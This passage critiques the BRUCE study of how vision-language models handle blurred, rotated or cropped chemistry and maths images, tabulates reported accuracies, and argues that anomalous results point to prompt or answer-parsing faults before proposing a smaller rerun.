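Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested both kinds together in *BRUCE*. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions in chemistry and mathematics, and applied blur, low contrast, rotation and central cropping to the images, each at four strengths. Three of the models were commercial: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. The table compares accuracy on clean images with average accuracy on damaged ones for two of the three datasets.

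| Model | ScienceQA chemistry, clean | Damaged | MathVista, clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 32.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 69.6% | 68.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 71.9% | 69.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
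| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7% | 73.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

Commercial models appear no more robust than open ones. The commercial models lost 4.5 to 15 points on ScienceQA, while the open models lost at most 4. InternVL2.5-8B did particularly well for its size.

Several results are too strange to support that conclusion. On the third dataset, MMJEE, Claude Opus 4.7 answered none of the clean chemistry questions correctly. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error as the explanation, partly because repeated runs gave the same result. But those runs used the same prompts and the same program for reading the answers, so they would have repeated any error in either. Claude also averaged 13.6% on MMJEE when part of each image was missing. On ScienceQA it averaged 68.7% with parts of the images missing, 10 points more than with complete images. A fault in the prompts or in reading the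 answers would explain these results better than a weakness in vision.

Gemini may have been tested on different questions from the other models. The other models' clean scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 94 ScienceQA items and 540 MathVista items, but Gemini's 58.00% and 32.00% don't for either total. LLaVA's perfect stability is also doubtful evidence of robustness, since a model that didn't use the pictures would produce the same result.

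*BRUCE* therefore gives no good reason to think that larger commercial models are unaffected by damaged images, and no reliable estimate of how much accuracy they lose. Newer models have also replaced the commercial ones it tested.

A more direct test would rerun a few revealing conditions from an existing suite on a current frontier model. For MMBench, these could be the clean images, no image, the strongest upsampling, the strongest elastic distortion and the mildest glass blur. Running these five conditions on the 869 items that Saxena and colleagues sampled would take about 4,300 answers. The researchers should save the full responses and read some of them before calculating scores, because an accuracy near zero on clean images usually means something has gone wrong with the test.
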